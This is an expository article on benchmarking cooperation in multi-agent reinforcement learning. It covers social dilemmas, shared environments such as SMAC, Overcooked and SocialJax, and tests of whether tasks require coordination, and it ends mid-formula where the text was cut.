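# Shared algorithms and environments for benchmarking cooperation in multi-agent machine learning

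## What a cooperation benchmark measures

A cooperation benchmark is a collection of simulated games for comparing methods of training agents that have to act together. Each game, or environment, fixes the rules, what each agent can observe and do, and what reward it gets. Researchers train agents with some method, let them play, and report a number, usually the reward the agents collected or the share of games they won. What researchers can infer about cooperation from that number depends on the game's structure and on how they ran the comparison.

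The wider aim comes from a research programme called Cooperative AI. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets it the task of helping people and machines find ways to raise their joint welfare. The programme takes the agents' basic preferences as given and studies what prevents agents from achieving gains they could share. Making a machine want what its owner wants is a separate problem, usually called alignment. In one of the paper's examples, a car needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic, and another driver would make room only if the car could commit to moving along and not settling in front. For learning agents, the paper calls for environments in which cooperative capabilities are "crucial to success, non-trivial, learnable, and measurable". A game can be popular as a benchmark without meeting all these criteria.

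### Learning among other learners

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. It observes, acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule that maps what it has observed to actions, to collect more reward over time. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) explains why this is harder when several agents learn in the same environment. Whenever one agent improves, the environment changes for the others, so a response that works well now may work poorly after the next update. And if all agents receive one common reward, they can't tell from it who earned it, since an agent that did something useful gets the same reward as one that wandered about.

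The standard model of this situation is the stochastic game, also known as a Markov game. Take n agents. At step t the environment is in a state s(t). Agent i receives an observation oᵢ(t), which may reveal only part of the state, and picks an action aᵢ(t). The actions of all the agents together form the joint action a(t), which fixes the probabilities P(s(t+1) | s(t), a(t)) of the next state and gives each agent its own reward rᵢ(s(t), a(t)). A policy πᵢ maps everything that agent i has observed and done so far to a probability distribution over its next action. If π stands for the policies of all the agents, the value of π to agent i is

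Vᵢ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(s(t), a(t)) ], with 0 ≤ γ < 1,

where E is the average over chance events and the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 20 that arrives after 100 steps is worth about 7.3 at the start.

A joint policy π is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its own value by changing only its own policy. That is, Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′, where π₋ᵢ denotes the other agents' policies. π is Pareto-optimal if no other joint policy π′ gives one agent a higher value without giving another a lower one.

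An equilibrium need not be Pareto-optimal, even when the agents' payoffs are identical. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) includes an old example, the climbing game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions and receive the same payoff. The best pair of actions gives each agent 11, but another pair that gives each agent 7 is also an equilibrium. To get from 7 to 11, both agents have to switch at once, and if only one switches, each gets −30. Agents that learn by trying small changes can easily stay at 7.

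### Three small games

Dafoe and colleagues sort games by how far the agents' interests agree. The games range from pure common interest to pure conflict, where one side's gain is always the other's loss and there is nothing to cooperate about. In between are mixed-motive games, in which the agents' interests only partly agree. Three two-player games show the differences that a benchmark has to account for. Each table lists the row agent's payoff first.

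Pure coordination:

| | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| **B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **S** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both agents are rewarded for matching, regardless of which option they match on. They fail only if they follow different conventions, and whether a researcher notices that failure depends on which policies are paired. Suppose a researcher trains a method ten times, each time from a different random seed, and five runs settle on B and five on S. In self-play, where each policy meets the partner it trained with, the average payoff is a perfect 1. In cross-play, where policies from different runs meet, 20 of the 45 possible pairings match and the average falls to 0.44.

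The Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of the usual kind (C for cooperate, D for defect):

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. It is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto-optimal. A social dilemma is a game in which all agents do better if all cooperate, but greed or fear gives each a reason to defect. If the agents play this game repeatedly, each can cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. Against this strategy, cooperating forever earns 3/(1 − γ) and defecting at once earns 5 + γ/(1 − γ), so cooperation is at least as good whenever γ is 0.5 or more. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, and learning can end there. Cross-play alone would not reveal this, because policies that always defect earn 1 per round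 both with their own training partners and with each other's.

Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together and differ about which:

| | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| **B** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **S** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Neither agent gains by leaving the other alone at a concert, so neither is tempted to defect. There are two Pareto-optimal equilibria, and each agent prefers a different one. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) calls such a game a bargaining problem. This table and the coordination table come from that paper. In this symmetric version, the agents can let a fair coin that both can see choose the equilibrium, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.5. In asymmetric versions, even well-meaning agents may disagree about what is fair.

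A low score therefore has a different cause in each game. In the first, the agents lacked a common convention. In the second, temptation or distrust kept them from cooperating. In the third, each may have held out for the agreement it preferred. A method that fixes one of these problems may not fix the others. Stastny and colleagues argue that the mixed-motive environments researchers usually study resemble the Prisoner's Dilemma in having a single cooperative outcome that everybody can accept. If they are right, success in those environments does not show that agents can bargain.

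### The environments in common use

Most published comparisons use a few games that are far larger than these tables. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents one of them, SMAC, which is built on the video game StarCraft II. Each agent commands one unit in a skirmish against an army controlled by the game's own script. Agents see only what is within a fixed radius and share a team reward, and the score is the proportion of battles won.

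Overcooked puts two cooks in a small kitchen laid out on a grid. In the version that *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced, they put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, dish up the soup and serve it, and each delivery gives both cooks a reward of 20. Researchers still use this version, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports cross-play returns on its five original kitchens.

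In Level-Based Foraging, agents move around a grid collecting food. Every agent and every item has a level, and a group can pick up an item only if the levels of its members add up to at least the item's level. Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They share a score and use a limited supply of hints to help one another play cards in the right order.

In Cleanup, the best-known gridworld dilemma, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only while some agent keeps a river clean. Cleaning earns no reward and takes time away from eating, so each agent earns more if another does it. Cleanup is a sequential social dilemma, meaning that cooperating and defecting are long courses of action rather than single moves.

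SMAC, Overcooked and Hanabi are team tasks, meaning that all agents receive the same reward. The type of Level-Based Foraging depends on how it is set up. Agents Lab's *Multi-Agent Learning Environments*, an overview of such games, classes it as mixed because it supports several kinds of task. In some, one agent can pick up certain items alone, and in others every agent must load the same item at the same moment. Papoudakis and colleagues made it a team task by giving all agents identical rewards. Two papers that report results on Level-Based Foraging can therefore have studied different problems.

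Team tasks are popular partly because they are easy to score. All agents share one reward, so a higher score is better for everyone. Samvelyan and colleagues say that cooperative problems avoid the difficulties of evaluating games in which agents' interests differ, such as choosing which opponents to test against. Two-player games of pure conflict are also easy to score, since distance to a Nash equilibrium may be the only metric they need, according to *A Meta-Game Evaluation Framework for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Mixed-motive games are harder to score because a result can be good for one agent and bad for another, and it changes with the partner.

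The research programme nevertheless focuses on mixed-motive settings. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of a course for newcomers, gives three reasons: most real interactions are of this kind, they produce harder problems, and companies already have a commercial motive to make agents work well in fully cooperative settings. So team tasks, though the easiest to score, matter less to the field's stated aim. Agents can also do well in some of them with little coordination, which further weakens them as tests of cooperation.

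### Why researchers want a shared repository

A repository of algorithms and environments contains working implementations of both behind a common interface, so that any algorithm can run on any compatible environment. It usually includes the settings for each training run and tools for evaluating and plotting results. Samvelyan and colleagues released one, PyMARL, alongside SMAC, and Papoudakis and colleagues extended it as EPyMARL. *JaxMARL* (2023) reimplemented existing environments and baseline algorithms (standard methods against which researchers compare new ones) in a framework that runs them much faster.

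*BenchMARL* (Bettini, Prorok and Moens, 2023) presents a library of shared algorithms and environments for benchmarking multi-agent learning. Its basic unit is the experiment, which fixes one algorithm, one task, one neural-network model, a random seed and the training settings. A benchmark is a set of experiments that vary in algorithm, task or model and share the remaining settings where possible. At its release, the library offered nine algorithms and 101 tasks from five families of environments. All settings are stored in files separate from the program code, so another laboratory can rerun an experiment from the same files without searching through the original scripts.

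In 2019, Samvelyan and colleagues observed that most papers in the field used one-off toy problems, which could be too simple or tuned to the algorithm being proposed. They also noted that the 2017 paper that introduced sequential social dilemmas was released without an implementation that others could use.

SMAC gave researchers a common task, but the results they reported on it were still inconsistent. In *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022) reviewed 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022 and collected the results reported for QMIX, the most popular algorithm among them. On several SMAC maps, QMIX had very different scores in different papers. They looked for the cause on one map and found that different versions of the environment and different lengths of training explained some of the spread. A gap remained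 after they controlled for both, and for every other detail that the papers disclosed.

The choice of tasks can distort a comparison just as much. In the original SMAC data, QMIX clearly beats VDN, an older and simpler method, over 14 maps. Gorsane and colleagues kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a common selection in published work. QMIX's advantage in final performance disappeared, and VDN learned faster. These findings concern papers up to 2022, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes multi-agent evaluation as fragile. It lists the map, the number of agents, reward shaping, an implementation detail and the seed, any of which can make a method look strong.

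The other argument for sharing is that it saves computation and labour. Papoudakis and colleagues spent 138,916 processor hours comparing nine algorithms on 25 tasks, close to sixteen years on a single processor, excluding the search for good settings. Few groups can repeat this for every new idea, and without a trusted set of baseline results they are tempted to copy numbers from papers that used other settings. Testing on several benchmarks also requires maintaining many incompatible pieces of software, which *TABX* (2026) describes as prohibitive. Benchmarks also vary widely in what they give newcomers to build on. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) compared the materials released for various benchmarks and found a paper, a repository and a training framework for SMAC. The training code for Overcooked is deprecated, and for Dota 2, the game OpenAI used in a well-known demonstration, neither the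 training code nor the trained agents' weights were released.

A common interface lets many algorithms run on many tasks, but it doesn't ensure that the tasks are well chosen. Before treating a score from such a collection as evidence about cooperation, researchers need to check whether the task required cooperation or whether the agents could have scored as well while ignoring one another. They also need to check that the comparison was fair, meaning that every method faced the same version of the environment, had an equal training budget and was tuned equally carefully.

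## Checking whether a team task needs coordination

Agents can score well on a team task that looks cooperative without paying any attention to one another. The maintainers of a repository can test for this by removing or replacing something the agents might rely on and measuring how much the score drops. Four such checks are practical to run before admitting a task: hiding every observation except the current timestep, removing the agents' memory, hiding their partners from view, and swapping a partner for one from another training run. All but the swap require retraining from scratch, because a network trained with a full view tends to fail when part of its input is blanked, even if the task doesn't require that part.

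### Agents that see only the clock

If a battle always begins in the same way and the same actions always have the same effects, the best joint plan produces one fixed series of events. The agents could therefore follow a list of actions chosen in advance, without observing the game. Researchers call such a policy open-loop. It has the form aᵢ(t) = fᵢ(t), meaning that the action depends only on the time step and on which agent is acting.

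Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, looked for such policies in SMAC, the StarCraft benchmark. They used QMIX and MAPPO. MAPPO adjusts each agent's policy directly and, during training only, judges the results with a value estimate based on the full state. One version of each method saw the usual SMAC observations plus the time step, while the open-loop version saw only the time step and the agent's identity.

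On several maps, including 2s3z and 3s5z, the blind MAPPO agents won as often as the sighted ones. On 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m, the sighted agents were clearly better, but the blind ones still won many battles. The open-loop approach failed completely on only four of the 14 maps. On 2c_vs_64zg, blind MAPPO learned nothing while blind QMIX did well, so a single algorithm's failure doesn't prove that a task requires sight.

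A high blind score shows that agents can succeed without reacting to anything, but they may still be acting together. In SMAC, good teams concentrate their fire on one enemy at a time, and agents can memorise which enemy to shoot at step 12 just as they can memorise where to walk. If the blind score is low, agents have to react to something, but that may be only the enemy rather than their teammates.

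Ellis and colleagues' replacement benchmark, SMACv2, randomizes each team's units and starting positions in every episode and gives the unit types different sight and attack ranges. The open-loop policy failed to learn a good strategy on any of the new maps.

Other environments have the same weakness in a more extreme form. MABrax divides a simulated robot's body among several agents, which have to make it move forward. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents with no input at all, not even the time step, still earned non-trivial rewards with a range of robot bodies.

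### Agents without memory

Most team benchmarks hide part of the state, on the assumption that agents will then have to remember what they saw and work out what their partners know. To test this, researchers train a recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from one step to the next, and a feed-forward network, which responds only to the current observation.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, made this comparison in 37 scenarios. These came from Overcooked, Hanabi, MABrax, SMAX (a fast reimplementation of SMAC and SMACv2) and MPE, a set of small games in which agents move around a plane. They trained with MAPPO and with IPPO, in which each agent learns independently. For each pair of runs with the same seed, environment and algorithm, they calculated

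Δ = J(recurrent) − J(feed-forward),

where J is the average reward per episode in evaluation. They then used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works from the signs and ranks of the differences, to check whether the median of Δ was above zero. Only 43% of the scenarios needed memory for high scores.

The 2025 experiments suggest why. In Hanabi, feed-forward agents scored almost the same as recurrent ones, but the observation included the entire discard pile, which a human player might have to remember. In MABrax, the feed-forward agents did better. A recurrent network can always ignore its memory, so its worse results must come from being harder to train, and the same difficulty could hide a real benefit of memory in another task. A non-significant difference over a few seeds is also weak evidence that memory is useless.

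Memory and coordination are separate requirements. A lone robot in a maze needs memory. Two people carrying a table in plain sight of each other need very little memory, but they have to coordinate at every step. A task that fails the memory test may therefore still be a good test of coordination, as long as nobody presents it as a test of reasoning about hidden information.

### Agents that cannot see their partners

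In this test, the researcher retrains the agents while hiding only their partners' positions, health and actions. If the score holds, the agents don't need to watch each other, though they may have settled on fixed roles during training. If it falls, information about partners matters, though perhaps only for avoiding collisions.

Ellis and colleagues ran a related test that takes fewer resources. They took trained QMIX teams and fitted a second network to predict QMIX's estimates of future reward with parts of the input hidden. Hiding everything but the clock raised the error by at most 7% of the average estimate on the SMAC maps they tested, and by at least 12% on the SMACv2 maps. Hiding only the allies also raised the error noticeably in SMACv2. This shows that the expected reward depends on the allies, but not that agents respond to them, because losing an ally makes defeat more likely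 even if no agent reacts.

Removing the partner from the game is a cruder test. In Overcooked's Cramped Room, either cook can do every step of making soup alone. Two cooks would probably deliver more soup than one even if they ignored each other, so a lower score after removing one could come from the lost labour and would not show that the task needs coordination.

Tessera and colleagues' 2026 study also offers measures that researchers can compute from recorded play. The most useful here is directed action information:

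DAI(i→j) = (1/T) Σₜ I(past of i ; aⱼ(t) | past of j).

I(X ; Y | Z) is the amount of information X provides about Y once Z is known, and T is the length of the episode. The measure is positive if knowing agent i's past, in addition to agent j's own past, helps predict j's next action. Among three MPE games, it was highest in Speaker-Listener, where an agent that can't move knows the goal and has to guide its partner using a narrow message channel. The measure can also be positive because both agents respond to the same outside event.

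Another of their measures, private information flow, also conditions on j's current observation. If each agent chooses its action only from its own history and observation, these determine that action's probabilities, so an exact calculation would give zero. Positive values would then have to come from the approximations used in practice, which makes them weaker evidence. All these measures describe the policies that a particular algorithm learned, and another algorithm might solve the same task differently.

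### A partner from another training run

Agents can do well with their training partners and badly with strangers even when the task does not need coordination. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) list three possible causes of such a drop. Training may have ended in a poor policy, the stranger may lead the agent into situations it has never seen, or the two may follow incompatible conventions. They regard only the last as a true coordination problem.

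A guessing game illustrates the difference. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of N buttons, which lights one of 2N bulbs. Whichever button she presses, the bulb's number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can always guess the animal from the bulb without any prior agreement with Alice. Ten pairs trained separately still failed when the researchers mixed them, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs his own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every Alice.

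To see whether the same thing happens in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents for each of the five original kitchens with PPO, the algorithm on which MAPPO and IPPO build. They then trained ten more with varied starting points. At intervals they let all pairs of policies play, saved every tenth state, and started later training episodes from states drawn from that pool. Each policy still trained only with itself. The scores were:

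| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

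Gessler and colleagues conclude that unseen states cause most of the failures and that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing coordination with strangers. The results in Forced Coordination support these conclusions well. In Coordination Ring, a gap of 71 between self-play and cross-play remains, although cross-play doubled and the gap would be much smaller if self-play had not improved too. All ten policies also drew their starting states from one pool, which may have led them to form similar habits, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the benefit of wider experience.

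OvercookedV2, a new version of the game, limits what each cook can see and shows the recipe to only some of them. In one kitchen, the cook who sees the recipe can reveal it by pressing a button, which carries a penalty. Ordinary agents there scored 154 in self-play and −55 in cross-play, and varied starts improved cross-play only to −17. Agents used conventions, such as leaving a certain ingredient on the counter as a signal, that unfamiliar partners didn't understand. In another new kitchen, Demo Cook Simple, varied starts raised cross-play from 36 to 112 and cut the gap between self-play and cross-play from 138 to 54. Each layout therefore has to be checked separately, because a good result in one doesn't carry over to the rest of the suite.

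Swapping partners can also reveal agents that never learned to watch their partners. In the Prediction Game from Tessera and colleagues' 2025 paper, four agents each choose an action and predict the others' choices, and all share a reward for accuracy. Each agent sees the previous actions of its two neighbours. Recurrent agents scored 9.97, and blind agents scored 8.94. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with ones that followed a fixed cycle, the scores fell to 4.80 and 4.57, respectively. Seeing the neighbours' actions was of almost no use with either set of partners.

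New agents then trained alongside the fixed-cycle partners, which began each episode at a random point in their cycle. Recurrent agents learned to predict the partners, feed-forward agents did worse, and blind agents failed. The learning method could therefore train agents to predict their partners, but the original game did not require it. These experiments used only IPPO, and a partner with a fixed cycle is a more unusual replacement than one from another training run.

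### Why the gap between two scores is not a measure of coordination

Take an invented example. In some battle game, a team with full observations wins 90% of its games and a team that sees only the clock wins 75%. It would be natural to report the remaining 15 points as the part of the score that comes from coordination. Suppose, though, that a researcher trains two more teams:

| What the agents see, besides the clock | Games won (invented figures) |
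|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% |
| Partners | 80% |
| Enemies | 88% |
| Partners and enemies | 90% |

Agents that see enemies but not partners gain 13 of the 15 points. Seeing partners adds 2 points if the team also sees enemies and 5 if it doesn't, so it doesn't account for a fixed share of the 15. Even those few points might come from agents simply avoiding one another.

The subtraction can also underestimate coordination, because the blind team's 75% may rest on a memorised joint attack, which is itself a form of coordination. The 75% also depends on the algorithm used. With better tuning the blind team might win 82%, which would reduce the estimate of coordination from 15 points to 8 even though the game had not changed. The 15 points measure how much observing the game helps under this training procedure.

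### Scoring joint work separately

Another approach is to build an environment that rewards joint work separately. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) does this with Alem, a survival game released in June 2026. Three agents gather resources, craft tools and fight monsters over nine levels. In each episode, the program marks some trees, ores, building sites and monsters as joint tasks. Some of these tasks require two or three agents to act on the same target in the same step. In others, called handovers, one agent starts a job and another has to finish it within a time limit. The joint tasks change from episode to episode, so agents can't memorise where to meet.

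The difficulty setting makes joint tasks harder to carry out without changing the map or the number of joint tasks. The time limit for a handover is 9 to 17 steps on Easy and 3 to 6 on Hard. Agents also have specialities, and their chance of succeeding at another agent's speciality drops from 70% on Easy to 10% on Hard. Alem is not strictly a team task, because by default each agent gets its own reward and only those who take part in a joint task receive its bonus.

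An agent can earn at most 217 points for base tasks, such as collecting wood or making a sword, and 159 for coordination. Tessera and colleagues report each as a percentage of its own maximum. Thirteen language models played from text descriptions, without training on the game, in teams made up of copies of one model. For comparison, the researchers trained agents with four reinforcement-learning algorithms and reported the best result for each training budget. Each cell gives the base score first and the coordination score second, in per cent:

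| Agents | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1 / 18.0 | 15.1 / 23.4 | 13.8 / 17.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1 / 7.0 | 10.0 / 4.0 | 11.8 / 4.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9.6 / 8.6 | 9.7 / 10.6 | 7.3 / 8.8 |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.7 / 6.6 | 5.5 / 7.0 | 5.6 / 6.9 |
| Trained, 100 million steps | 11.6 / 20.0 | 12.1 / 17.0 | 12.2 / 5.6 |
| Trained, 1 billion steps | 21.0 / 22.0 | 20.1 / 19.8 | 13.6 / 17.6 |

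GPT-5.4 had the second-best base score among the language models at every difficulty, but on Hard its coordination score was below the 9.5% reached by Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller model. Their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. A combined score would have hidden this result. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the coordination score of agents trained for a billion steps.

On Hard, removing the message channel cut Gemini's coordination score from 17.5% to 5.3%, but its base score only from 13.8% to 11.6%. For Gemma 4 31B, the coordination score fell from 8.8% to 3.8% and the base score rose slightly. This is good evidence that the coordination score measures something that depends on agents informing one another. Reducing reasoning lowered both scores for both models, while removing the private notepad lowered Gemini's coordination score to 13.1% but hardly changed Gemma's. Mixed-model teams scored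 close to the average of their members' scores in single-model teams.

In agents trained for 100 million steps, going from Easy to Hard reduced the coordination score from 20.0% to 5.6% but left the base score about the same. In agents trained for a billion steps, the same change also reduced the base score, from 21.0% to 13.6%, perhaps because poor results outside an agent's speciality affect ordinary work too. In a separate test, Gemma 4 31B earned 12.8% of the base reward when playing alone and 7.3% in the full game on Hard, so partners and joint tasks also made ordinary progress harder.

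The coordination score also depends on skills other than coordination. Building a shelter together takes ten units of wood and five of stone, so a team that can't collect them gets no credit even if its agents would cooperate. The trained agents earned nothing from construction even after a billion steps. The text interface also gives language models a list of which targets need several agents and how many, so they don't have to discover that. The closed models, Gemini and GPT-5.4, played only ten games at each difficulty, so Gemini's coordination score on Hard could be anywhere from 13.5% to 21.5%.

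### What a task that fails is still good for

Defenders of the older team tasks can reply that the tasks also tested whether agents could find a good joint plan, which is a hard optimisation problem even when carrying out the plan requires no observations. In the climbing game from the previous section, for example, agents observe nothing, so a blind policy can earn the maximum reward, yet learning agents still get stuck below it. Ellis and colleagues accept that SMAC's action sequences can be difficult to discover.

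SMAC can also be used to study credit assignment, the problem of telling which agent earned a shared reward. *Environment Design for Cooperative AI* (Amo, 2023) lists this among the challenges SMAC focuses on. Agents also have to learn not to waste shots on an enemy that a teammate is about to finish off. Both challenges remain even though the battle starts the same way each time.

In *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for tasks without opponents. In large Level-Based Foraging grids, agents must search widely together before they earn any reward. In Box Pushing, the large box moves only if two agents push it simultaneously. Other tasks test whether an algorithm can handle many agents or image input. Algorithms that lead on SMAC can fall behind standard baselines on these tasks, so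 the tasks do reveal differences in performance between algorithms.

The reply is sound as long as the claim matches the task. If a new algorithm learns a fixed SMAC battle faster than QMIX, that is evidence of better optimisation or credit assignment, and a repository has good reason to keep the map as a test of these. It should label the map accordingly and report the blind policy's win rate next to the full policy's, so that nobody cites the result as evidence that the agents respond to one another.

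## Checking whether an environment contains a social dilemma

A low score in a mixed-motive environment may mean that temptation or distrust kept the agents from cooperating, or just that they played badly. To tell these apart, researchers first need to know whether the game gives its players a reason to defect. They can read this off a payoff table, but it is harder to establish in a gridworld because no single action counts as cooperating. *Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster et al., 2024) describes two ways to cooperate in Cleanup: the agents can take turns at the river, or each can keep one stretch of it clean. A table with one row for "clean" and one for "eat" can't distinguish the two.

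### Treating whole policies as moves

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, got around this by treating a whole policy as one move. They trained some policies that behaved cooperatively and others that defected, played them against each other, and averaged the rewards over many episodes. In a symmetric two-player game, this gives four numbers for the agent in the rows:

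| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | R | S |
| **Agent defects** | T | P |

The environment is a sequential social dilemma if these numbers meet four conditions:

- R > P: mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation is better than cooperating with a defector.
- 2R > T + S: two agents do better by always cooperating than by taking turns at exploiting each other.
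- T > R, or P > S, or both. If T > R, an agent gains by exploiting a cooperator (greed). If P > S, an agent that faces a defector does better by defecting too (fear).

One of the two games Leibo and colleagues studied was Gathering, in which two agents collect apples and can fire a beam. Two hits remove the rival for a while, leaving all the apples to the shooter. Leibo and colleagues trained cooperators with plentiful apples and short removals, and defectors with scarce apples and long removals. They then played these policies against each other under each combination of apple supply and removal time. Most of the combinations that met the conditions for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas, with both greed and fear. Other combinations did not meet the conditions, so maintainers who change such a setting in a repository's environment have to repeat the check.

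In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey and earn more if both are nearby when one catches it. Agents with larger neural networks defected less in Wolfpack but more in Gathering. Leibo and colleagues explain that the harder skill is hunting together in Wolfpack but aiming the beam at a moving rival in Gathering. The same change in the agents can therefore have opposite effects in two games with the same kind of payoff table, which is a reason to keep both games.

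### Greed, fear and sampling error

Leibo and colleagues give the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4. R is larger than both P and S, and 2R = 6 is larger than T + S = 4. Greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) are both 1.

If T is 2.5 instead, the first three conditions still hold, but T − R is −0.5, so an agent with a cooperating partner does best by cooperating. There is no greed, but fear is still 1, so the game is still a social dilemma, called a Stag Hunt. If an agent expects its partner to cooperate with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p for cooperating and 2.5p + (1 − p) for defecting, so cooperating is better only if p is above two thirds. Trust between the agents would solve this game but not the first one, where each agent would still be tempted to defect.

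In a gridworld, all four payoffs are estimates. In an invented example, T averages 3.2 and R averages 3.0, each over 25 episodes, and rewards have a standard deviation of 1 between episodes. The standard error of the difference is √(1/25 + 1/25), or about 0.28, so the 95% confidence interval for T − R runs from about −0.35 to 0.75. Because this interval includes zero, it is uncertain whether greed (T > R) is present. If P − S is clearly positive, the game is a dilemma either way, and only its type is uncertain. If P − S is also close to zero, it is unclear whether the game is a dilemma.

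About 200 episodes per pairing would narrow the interval to 0.2 on either side. But more episodes only average out luck within the game. Another training run might produce a more skilful defector, and measuring how much that affects the results requires more training runs.

### Counting cooperators in larger groups

With more than two players, an agent's reward depends on how many of the others cooperate. Let C(k) be the average reward of an agent that cooperates when k of its co-players do, and D(k) its average reward if it defects instead. A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots both against k. With two players, C(1), C(0), D(1) and D(0) are R, S, T and P.

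An environment with N players is a social dilemma if C(N − 1) is larger than both D(0) and C(0), and if defecting pays more than cooperating when few co-players cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both. As an example, suppose four players have one coin each, and the game doubles whatever they put into a common pot and divides it equally among all four:

| Co-players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
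|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for contributing, C(k) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Reward for keeping the coin, D(k) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Keeping the coin always earns 0.5 more, so players have both greed and fear as motives to defect. Yet each player earns 2 if everyone contributes and only 1 if no one does. In other games the two lines cross, and defecting earns more only on one side of the crossing point.

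*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes how Hughes and colleagues applied this check to Cleanup in 2018. They trained defectors by preventing them from cleaning, and cooperators by giving them a small additional reward for the group's success. The diagram showed greed, since an agent with four cooperating co-players earned more by defecting. Data from human players showed the same pattern.

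### Nine environments in SocialJax

In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew Schelling diagrams for nine environments, most of which they adapted from Melting Pot, an older suite of multi-agent games. They trained cooperators on a shared reward and defectors on their individual rewards, then evaluated mixed groups over 30 episodes.

| Environment | What the agents do | Motive to defect |
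|---|---|---|
| Coins | Collect coins, some of which cost the other agent points | Fear |
| Harvest: Open | Pick apples that regrow only near other apples | Fear |
| Harvest: Closed | The same, in two rooms with one entrance each | Fear |
| Harvest: Partnership | The same, but each room has two entrances and needs two guards | Fear |
| Gift Refinement | Give away tokens, which triple in number when given | Fear |
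| Mushrooms | Eat mushrooms that reward the eater, everyone, or only the others | Fear |
| Cleanup | Clean a river so that apples grow | Greed |
| Coop Mining | Mine iron alone or more valuable gold in groups | Mainly greed |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | Collect "cooperate" or "defect" tokens, then meet and compare them | Mainly greed |

The diagrams also show how many defectors a group can tolerate. In Harvest: Open, a single defector does severe damage because it takes the last apple in a patch and nothing grows back. In Harvest: Closed, the group can tolerate one, because a defector that has emptied one room still has to find the entrance to the other. In Cleanup, apples grow only if at least three agents cooperate.

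Guo and colleagues also match each environment to a classic dilemma, but three of the matches don't fit the paper's own diagrams. They list Coins as a Prisoner's Dilemma, which requires both greed and fear. They list Mushrooms as Chicken, which has greed but no fear, and Coop Mining as a Stag Hunt, which has fear but no greed. A repository should label each environment from its measured diagram, not from what the designers intended.

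All this requires many training runs, so speed matters. SocialJax uses JAX, a Python library that can run thousands of copies of a game at once on a graphics processor. With 4,096 copies on one Nvidia A100, Cleanup runs at about 610,000 steps per second and Coins at 3.4 million, compared with 2,700 and 12,000 for a single copy of the original games. The gain comes from running many copies in parallel, since a single JAX copy is slower than the original.

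Training on Coins for a billion steps takes less than three hours in SocialJax, compared with about 150 hours for the faster of two publicly available Melting Pot training programs. Guo and colleagues extrapolated the Melting Pot figure from the program's measured speed. The tasks also differ slightly, because Melting Pot gives agents pixels and SocialJax gives them a grid of numbers.

### How much reward agents would have to share

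A Schelling diagram can show that agents are tempted to defect, but it doesn't say what it would take to change their minds. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measure this by making agents share their rewards. Each of n agents keeps a fraction s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so agent i ends up with

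Rᵢ′ = s Rᵢ + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] Σ Rⱼ,

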